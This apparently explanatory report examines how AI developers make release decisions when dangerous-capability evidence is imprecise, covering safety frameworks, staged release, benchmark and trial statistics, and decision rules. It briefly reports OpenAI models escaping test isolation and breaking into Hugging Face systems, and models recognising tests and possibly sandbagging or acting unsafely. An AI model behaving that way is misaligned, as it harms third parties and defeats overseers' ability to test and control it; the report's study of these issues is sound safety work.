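# Go or no-go decisions on releasing AI models when the evidence about their capabilities is imprecise

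## What a release decision is and why its evidence is imprecise

A release decision, or go or no-go decision, is an AI developer's choice to make a model available, restrict it, delay it or withhold it. This report concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which can write software, answer research-level science questions and work through long tasks on a computer. Many of the abilities that make these models useful also make them risky. A model that helps a student fix a failed laboratory experiment might also help someone grow a pathogen, and a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help a thief as well as the bank. The developer therefore tries to work out before release whether the model is dangerous, but often has to decide with only a range of estimates, suggestive evidence or conflicting expert opinions.

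### From a test result to an approval

Most large developers follow roughly the same steps. They first run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Staff compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability the company defined in advance. If the model has reached the threshold, the company's rules require stronger safeguards. These include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), limits on who gets access, monitoring, and protection of the model's files against theft. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company does not release the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. It lists capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting a release in a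 slightly different group of nine.

At OpenAI, staff prepare one report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and another on how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reads both and judges how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. It then advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

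A decision not to release a model is seldom final. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards and assesses it again, until the risk is acceptable or the developer gives up on the release. They also point out that capability tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. That risk also depends on who will use the model, what they want from it and what other obstacles they face. So even with a perfect test, the approvers would still have a good deal to judge.

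### The steps of release and what the developer can take back

Release happens by degrees. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models that anyone may download and modify. Four steps matter most for the decision: use inside the company, access for vetted testers, public access through the company's servers, and publication of the model's weights.

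Inside the company, only employees use the model, and it runs on the developer's own machines. The developer can switch it off almost at once. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But switching a model off does not undo what it has already done. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with safeguards reduced to reveal the full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. No decision about outside release could have prevented this harm, because it happened during a test.

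OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, use by employees and outside release as separate stages, and EconoTimes reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. On this view, letting employees use a model is already a release decision. But Ziosi and colleagues found that outsiders know far less about how companies make that decision than about how they release models publicly.

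Vetted testers are outsiders, such as security researchers, whom the developer has chosen and checked. The developer can close their accounts and knows whom to ask if something goes wrong, though it cannot make them forget what they learned. Expanding access slowly also lets the developer learn things from small-scale use that it could not have learned at the first stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited number of the company's staff used a model built for long-running tasks and ran into new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had seen.

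With public access through servers, users send requests over the internet and the model stays under the developer's control. The developer can tighten the filters for everybody at once, ban an account or withdraw the model. But it cannot recall answers already given, so a user who has saved a set of instructions or working malicious software keeps it. Withdrawal also becomes more disruptive over time as other businesses build products on the model.

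Weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. Bengio and colleagues call publishing them irreversible. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can find the file elsewhere. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot force a fix onto copies already in circulation. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can respond when better tools appear, but a decision to publish the weights has to hold for all the tools that people will ever attach to the model.

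Theft can move a model directly from the most reversible step to the least reversible. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### Two errors and who pays for them

A developer can release a model that turns out to be dangerous, or it can hold back one that would have been safe.

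When a developer releases a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on third parties, the people whom an attacker infects or robs. They may never have used the model and had no say in its release. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a typical market failure, in which the developer bears only part of the harm to society and so has too little reason to spend on prevention. It is unclear whether courts would make the developer pay afterwards, partly because harms are difficult to trace to a particular design choice.

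When a developer withholds a safe model, it loses revenue and market share, which may go to less cautious competitors. Would-be users lose the model's benefits. OpenAI argues that people who defend computer systems have a brief "defender's window" in which advanced models let them find and repair flaws before attackers have comparable tools. If so, delaying a release can also harm people whose systems are attacked through flaws that defenders could have fixed. OpenAI sells these models and has an obvious interest in the argument, but the mechanism is plausible because defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them.

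These errors also differ in how visible they are. Releasing a dangerous model may cause a widely reported incident, while holding back a safe one causes no event, and nobody can show afterwards that it would have been harmless. This difference favors caution. Inside the company, however, the lost sales are easy to see and the harm to strangers is only a possibility, which favors release. It is not obvious which pressure is stronger in a given company.

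Release with safeguards is a middle option that risks smaller versions of both errors. Filters can turn away a vaccine researcher if they are too strict, or let a poisoner through if they are too loose. The size of either error depends on what else people can get. If anyone can already download a comparable model, withholding a new one prevents little harm. Some companies therefore look at marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that from existing models and other technologies. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate, so the total risk can become large even if each release looks harmless compared with the last.

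### Where the imprecision comes from

A well-informed evaluator may be able to give only a range, say 2 to 20 per cent, for the probability that a new model would help a novice make a weapon. Decision theorists call this an imprecise probability. The evidence can be imprecise for four reasons, which need different remedies.

Random noise is the most familiar source of imprecision. Suppose a developer sets its alarm threshold at 12 correct answers out of 20, and the model can solve half of all problems of that type. By luck alone, it will score 12 or more on about one test in four, and 8 or fewer just as often. Ziosi and colleagues add that small differences in prompt wording or software setup can shift results. More questions, more runs and more varied prompts reduce this sort of error.

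Repeating a test does not reduce a systematic gap between the test and the real task. Researchers would risk breaking laws and treaties if they tried to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so they test it on harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Even with a thousand volunteers, the result would leave open how far the model's help carries over to a weapon. The gap can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Multiple-choice questions let a model reach right answers by shortcuts, which inflates its score. Capability elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability by prompting, tools or training, and when it is weak, the score is too low. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outside groups, by surrounding some models with better software, got more hacking ability out of them than the pre-release tests had shown. They also note that models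 increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

Vague wording of the threshold is a separate problem that would remain even if the measurement were perfect. In the rules that METR collected, Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use such weapons. OpenAI's was whether it gave novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. If a flawless trial found that 30 per cent of novices completed a task with the model and 20 per cent without it, no further trial could settle whether that difference counts as significant help. The baseline matters as well, because a model that adds nothing to last year's chatbots may still add a lot to what a novice had in 2021.

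People who accept a result and agree on its wording can still disagree about what it means. One study found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts take capabilities like this as a sign that weapons have become somewhat easier to develop. Others reply that a novice would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. Both groups accept the 94 per cent figure but disagree about what stops a would-be attacker, which the test did not examine.

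### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about acceptable risk

The dispute over virology is about whether practical obstacles stop most novices, a factual question that better evidence could in principle settle. Reviewers can also disagree about a release when they agree on the facts. Suppose two reviewers both put the chance of serious misuse at 3 per cent. One would go ahead because the model will speed up medical research; the other thinks that no company should impose that risk on the public. More testing will not resolve their disagreement, since they already agree on what it would measure. They weigh the harms and benefits differently, so they differ over the decision threshold, which is the probability of danger above which the expected harm of going ahead exceeds the expected benefit.

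A dispute about how likely a harm is can sound the same as a dispute about how much risk is acceptable, because in both, one person says the model is safe enough and another says it is not. Asking each person for the probability of harm, and separately for the highest probability they would accept, usually shows which kind of dispute it is. Established risk management separates the two questions. Ziosi and colleagues explain that risk analysis estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, and risk evaluation then compares that estimate with criteria for what is acceptable. In American aviation, a public body, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own limits and express them as capability thresholds, in which a word like "significantly" can contain an unstated judgement about acceptable risk. Bengio and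 colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not exclude the possibility that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Ruling out that possibility means showing with enough confidence that a model has not reached a capability threshold. The developers could not show this, so they treated the models as having crossed the threshold, a step known as a precautionary designation. How likely the models were to provide real help, given the test results, is a question of fact. How small that probability must be before a company can call it ruled out is a question of acceptable risk. The phrase "could not rule out" gives no figure for either.

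The designation set the burden of proof, so the model got the stronger protection unless there was good evidence that it was below the threshold. That is a sensible response to an imprecise test, but it makes safety depend heavily on the safeguards, which are also imperfect. Developers have made them harder to bypass, yet Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed at a high rate. The response also works only while the model stays on the developer's servers. A company that plans to publish the weights cannot rely on filters to make up for uncertainty about the model's capabilities, because users can remove them.

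## Controlled tests of dangerous capability and their margins of error

Developers and outside researchers test for dangerous capability in three main ways. They can run an automated benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems that a computer marks. They can have specialists set the model a realistic task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and try to get its best performance. Or they can run a randomized trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. A randomized trial most directly informs a release decision, because it measures what people manage to do with the model. But it takes months, while a developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model.

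### What benchmarks and expert-led tests measure

A benchmark score can depend on how the questions are framed. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, asked seven models to choose suitable software for biological design. Many scored around 80 per cent on plain questions, such as which tool can design a protein, but all seven did worse when the choice came up inside a realistic research scenario. Refusals explain part of the drop, though models that rarely refused also did worse. An evaluator would have overestimated the models' ability at realistic work by using only the plain questions, and underestimated what a user could do after getting around refusals by counting those refusals as failures.

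A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their results no longer distinguish them. Biology benchmarks used to give some reassurance because models did worse on them than experts. As a METR essay (2026) explains, models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so they no longer suffice to rule out risk. However, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that although many tasks were no longer informative, a harder group still separated newer models from older ones.

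Specialists can sometimes get far better performance from a model than a standard benchmark shows. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the examples of a common type of memory flaw. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites earlier work by METR in which, on some tasks, differences of this kind mattered much more than differences between model versions.

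A weakness of expert-led tests is that they often involve few attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole chain of attack steps alone. It tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic made available only to selected organisations in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on such simulations. On one of the networks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model completed it at all. This difference could be due to chance. If two equally able models made 10 attempts each and had three successes between them, a given one of them would have all three about one time in ten. AISI therefore needed other evidence to support its conclusion,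 which it had.

### A randomized trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment.

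The five tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless laboratory virus as a stand-in. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who marked the results did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial, the researchers registered their main outcome as success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

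| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

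The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, by one person, but it did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner. Each P value is the chance of a gap at least that large in AI's favour if AI made no difference. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the gap in cell growing is significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. That comparison is weaker than the one for all participants, because those who stayed may differ between the groups in ways that random assignment no longer balances.

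The pooled estimate, which combines all five tasks in one statistical model, gives about an 85 per cent chance that AI helps at all on a typical task. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered. They also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the AI group.

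### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

Only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks, too few to show whether AI helped or hindered participants. The interval for the ratio of success rates, 0.24 to 2.62, is consistent with AI cutting the internet group's 6.6 per cent success rate to 1.6 per cent or raising it to 17 per cent.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the trial would still have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

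A developer has to decide what size of effect would change its decision, then check whether the interval excludes it. This trial did not rule out a doubling of a novice's chances, but it is fairly good evidence against a fivefold increase from the models tested. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future study found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

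The effect could be larger or smaller in real conditions than in the trial. The laboratory was already equipped, and participants did not have to acquire materials or combine the tasks into one project, as an attacker would. But 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment may be the best way to get advice on it. More practised users might gain more. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the laboratory.

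Tests of work done at a computer, with models of the same period, gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study was small, with 57 participants, and only some of them were randomly assigned, but the whole interval lies well above 1. A developer that had seen only this study would have been much more worried than one that had seen only the laboratory trial.

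### Why a result from mid-2025 says little about late 2026

Novices' lack of manual skill, which no chatbot can supply, is one explanation for the gap between the two studies. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models and found that planning errors were another. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17, which is a purely computational problem. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct fragments, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people began the hands-on stage with a combination and a method that could have worked.

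Twelve people succeeded, which is 21 per cent of the 56 but 41 per cent of the 29. The lower rate suggests that manual skill was a severe obstacle, while the higher one implies that bad advice caused some of the apparent clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, and they expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. It might not, since more than half of the 29 still failed, but the old result cannot show how much models that give better advice would help.

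Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and by November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* was reporting on GPT-6 Astra. The results from the internet-only group are more durable because they show how far novices get without AI, which experts had disputed, and give later trials a baseline.

### One set of results, two readings

Hacking ability is easier to test than biological ability, because an attack on a test system either works or fails and no laboratory is needed. Even so, people who looked at the evidence disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, compiled the public results and found that the answer depends on the skill.

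Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because some tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and because both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks. The gap became clear when researchers released harder benchmarks.

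Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, and no unsaturated benchmark measured it, so Epoch AI looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had reported. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May, just after Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to its partners. The increase may mean that Mythos Preview finds flaws that earlier models could not. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so people may just have been looking much harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

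Evidence is mixed on how much better Mythos Preview is than older models at finding software flaws. Mozilla rated it as equal to elite security researchers. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Measuring the gain would require giving an older model and Mythos Preview the same budget on the same code. Epoch AI concludes that the gain in finding flaws is unclear, but that the abilities of Mythos Preview and the modestly stronger Mythos 5 are more than hype.

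The choice of reading affects the release decision. If older models can find most of the flaws, withholding the new one does little to keep those flaws from attackers. The new model's advantage in building exploits would still be a reason for caution, since an attacker needs to both find flaws and exploit them. The tests also covered only part of the danger. Quinn reports on the technology site Digit that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

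### What repeated failure can prove

Suppose that a model fails a dangerous task in every one of n independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 60 failures the bound is 4.9 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 failures, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. After 10 failures the exact bound is 26 per cent, so the models that failed all ten attempts on AISI's network could have had a true success rate not far below the 30 per cent that Mythos Preview achieved.

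Whether a 5 per cent success rate is reassuring depends on the task. Someone who can try an attack on software 100 times, with a 5 per cent chance each time, has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. Someone who needs weeks and expensive materials for each attempt can make far fewer attempts and is much less likely to succeed. Evaluators who run six tasks a total of sixty times learn a good deal about those tasks but much less about a seventh.

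This arithmetic accounts only for chance, not for weak elicitation or the gap between a test and the real task. Better software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5 per cent to 71 per cent, and repeating the test with the original set-up would not have revealed that, however many times it was done.

Contamination, where a test's questions or answers have leaked into a model's training data, usually raises the score, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a dangerous capability. Zhang and colleagues had to stop collecting data on one benchmark early because participants had found its questions online, and a model may well have been trained on the same pages. Saturation, where a model passes nearly every task, removes the bound because there is no run of failures to count. Developers then have to find harder tests or use other evidence, such as surveys of their own staff.

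### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave more carefully than in real use, or deliberately do badly (sandbagging). *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of records from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At each of the three companies whose models the paper compared, the newest model did best.

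Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so they measured whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it acts on this unprompted. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control a simulated robot, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous episodes where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent of the other hazardous episodes. The link may not be causal, since the most blatant hazards might both look like tests and make the model cautious. In one episode, a model concluded that it was in a simulation where refusing might be correct, but carried out the hazardous step anyway.

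Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested have also produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews two of them. In one, inserting or removing such thoughts had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. In the other, manipulating awareness shifted safety-related behaviour, in directions that varied between models. This evidence does not justify subtracting a fixed amount from every test result. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes the more modest remedy of narrowing the safety claim wherever researchers have documented a difference between behaviour in tests and in use. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues is probably less exposed to this problem, because the messages come from real novices whose experiments are going wrong.

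### When the argument itself may be wrong

A safety argument can also fail as a whole. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

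Suppose a developer's analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The possibility that the analysis is sound contributes 0.99 × 0.000001, or about one in a million, to the overall risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed.

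The two added numbers are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the risk given a flaw is 0.1 per cent, the total falls to about one in 91,000. But a 1 per cent chance of a flaw is not unreasonably high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers under close scrutiny, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

They divide the possible flaws into theory, model and calculation, and the same division applies to capability tests. The background theory might be that the need for manual skill stops novices. The model might be that a harmless virus represents a dangerous one. Calculation includes recording and counting, and Rodriguez and colleagues found a problem in this step months after the laboratory trial was published.

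When a risk estimate is moderate, unknown flaws in the argument behind it could just as well mean the true risk is lower as higher, and correcting for them hardly matters. An estimate of one in a million, however, can rise much further than it can fall. Ord and colleagues argue that a case can still be good enough even though any argument may be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that everything fails together. If a developer argues both that a model lacks an ability and that its safeguards would stop misuse, and each argument has an independent 1 per cent chance of being flawed, both are flawed only once in 10,000 cases. Their independence is doubtful if the same small team tested both with the same tools.

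### Presence, absence and safety margins

A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, but one that fails may still have the ability if the evaluators did too little to draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart therefore conclude that tests can set a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one. They allow an exception in principle for misuse by people, because an evaluator who is better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities could take failure as good evidence of safety. A developer has some advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but it loses most of these if the weights are published or stolen. Even when the weights stay private, Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests draw out a model's abilities well enough to qualify for the exception.

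The usual reply is that developers do not need to find the exact limit of a model's abilities. They can test for easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and strengthen safeguards as soon as a model shows them. The gap between the easier abilities and the dangerous one then leaves a margin for errors in the test.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a mathematical model that shows how far the warning line must sit below the dangerous level. It places danger on a single scale and estimates an AI model's level as the highest that any test detects. In the simplest case, where the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of noticing that an AI model has crossed a line is 1 − e^(−kd), where d is how far it has gone past the line and k is the sensitivity of the tests. This chance is zero at the line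 itself and reaches 95 per cent when d is about 3/k, so for a 95 per cent chance the warning line must sit at least that far below the danger. If k is 3 for each generation of AI models, the margin is one generation, and halving the tests' sensitivity doubles it to two.

Nobody knows k precisely, and Bova and colleagues say that it will usually be hard to estimate. Barnett and Thiergart raise the more basic problem that abilities may not appear in the expected order. A single improvement in training could produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability together, or the gap between them could be shorter than the time between tests. These objections weaken the case for relying on a margin alone, but a margin still has some use because a developer that waits for proof of the dangerous ability itself has even less time to respond.

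The essay from METR suggests that researchers run randomized trials about twice a year and use the results to check the faster benchmarks that developers run on each new model in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million estimated for one leading biology benchmark, so cost is not the main obstacle. Developers would build safeguards before a trial showed the need for them, because good classifiers take months to develop. Even so, a model might be in use for a few months before a trial showed that it needed stronger protection. The essay therefore limits the plan to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, and to risks that are tolerable in the meantime.

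## Decision theory for a choice that cannot be undone

A developer that releases a model before a trial ends accepts some risk in the meantime. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, can quantify that risk if the developer is willing to put rough values on the benefit and the harm.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Release brings a benefit B if the model is safe and a loss L if it is dangerous, while withholding the model brings neither. The expected value of release is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

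(1 − p)B − pL

Withholding is worth zero, so the developer should go ahead only if this sum is positive. That requires (1 − p)B > pL, which is the same as B > p(B + L), and therefore

p < B/(B + L)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Suppose the loss from a dangerous model is 99 times the benefit from a safe one. With B = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 1 per cent, and the expected value of release is 1 − 100p.

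L is the average harm over everything that might follow if the model is dangerous, including the likely case that nobody manages to do much harm with it, rather than the size of the worst catastrophe. If a dangerous model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe 99,000 times as large as the benefit, and otherwise did no harm, L would be 99.

People who disagree about L will disagree about the threshold, even if they agree about the model. Raising L from 19 to 499 lowers the highest acceptable probability of danger from 5 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer that counted only a tenth of the loss, because the rest would fall on strangers, would use L = 9.9 instead of 99 and accept a probability of up to 9.2 per cent.

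### When the range straddles the threshold

Now suppose that the evidence supports only a range for p, from 0.2 to 5 per cent. Release is worth 0.8 at the bottom of the range and −4 at the top. The imprecision matters only because the range contains the threshold of 1 per cent. If the range stopped at 0.8 per cent, release would beat withholding at every probability in it. Pooling the two ends into one number does not obviously help, because the result depends on the method. Their arithmetic mean is 2.6 per cent, which favours withholding, while their geometric mean is exactly 1 per cent, which favours neither option.

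The best-known cautious rule for choosing with a set of probabilities is worst-case expected utility, where utility means value to the person choosing. The developer works out each option's expected value at every probability in the range and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest value is −4 for release and 0 for withholding, so the developer withholds. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions will choose as if following this rule. The distinctive condition is a liking for hedges, which means that if two gambles seem equally good to someone, a mixture of them must seem at least as good as either. The rule sets the chance of danger at 5 per cent, the highest figure the evidence allows, rather than treating danger as certain. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making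 under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the rule to playing against an opponent who picks the probability that hurts the player most.

Two other rules are more permissive. Under E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi formulated, an option is acceptable if it is the best at some probability in the range. Under maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley discussed, an option is acceptable unless a single alternative is better at every probability in the range. When the only options are release and withholding, both rules allow either.

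Maximality and E-admissibility can differ once there is a third option. Suppose the developer could release the model to a limited group, keeping 30 per cent of the benefit and 40 per cent of the loss. This is worth 0.22 at a probability of 0.2 per cent, −0.10 at 1 per cent and −1.70 at 5 per cent. Limited release is better than withholding at the bottom of the range and better than full release at the top, so maximality allows it. But it is never the best of the three, because full release is better below 1 per cent and withholding is better above it. E-admissibility therefore rules it out. This is sensible because the restriction removes 70 per cent of the benefit but only 60 per cent of the loss.

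The rules can also contradict each other. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) gives an example with three options: two opposite bets, each paying 1 if it wins, and a sure payment of 0.4. Each bet's probability of winning lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst-case rule selects the sure payment, E-admissibility forbids only the sure payment, and maximality allows all three options. Two careful committees with the same evidence can therefore disagree about whether a compromise is prudent or indefensible because they use different rules.

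A fourth approach, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the best and worst cases. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) gives the formula: multiply the lowest expected value by a weight α, multiply the highest by 1 − α, and add them. For release this gives

−4α + 0.8(1 − α) = 0.8 − 4.8α

which is positive only if α is below one-sixth. A developer that gives the two cases equal weight would withhold the model. The formula makes the degree of caution explicit, but nothing in the evidence determines α. It is a judgement about acceptable risk, and the developer could set it after seeing which value allows the release.

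The permissive rules are open to the same abuse in a different way. If both release and withholding are acceptable, something other than the evidence will settle the choice, and in a company that may well be the sales forecast. Levi's theory allows a second step for choosing between acceptable options, such as taking the one with the better worst case, which here would mean withholding. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines the rules in a similar way. It calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative at every probability in the set, and uses the worst-case rule for a weaker, subjective kind of rationality. On this approach, the developer should first look for an option that is better across the whole range and use the worst-case rule only if there is none.

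### Two objections to deciding with a range

Some philosophers and economists think it is a mistake to use a range of probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has a single probability for an event, however thin the evidence. He imagines someone whose probability for some event, say rain, runs from 10 to 80 per cent. This person knows in advance that they will be offered two bets, one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not, while Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both bets makes $5 whatever the weather.

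Bet A has a negative expected value at some probabilities in the range, and Bet B does at others. A permissive rule therefore lets the person refuse A and then B, ending up with nothing when accepting both would have guaranteed $5. A company could make the same mistake by withholding a model because it might be dangerous, then refusing to pay for better defences because it might be safe, when releasing the model and paying for the defences would have left everyone better off whether or not it was dangerous.

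Elga considers ways to repair the rules and rejects them. One is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, which is 45 per cent here. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45, and someone willing to be that exact about money has little reason not to be exact about probability. Another is to require the second choice to fit with the first. Elga replies that, for someone who cares only about money, Bet B has the same payoffs whether or not they turned down Bet A.

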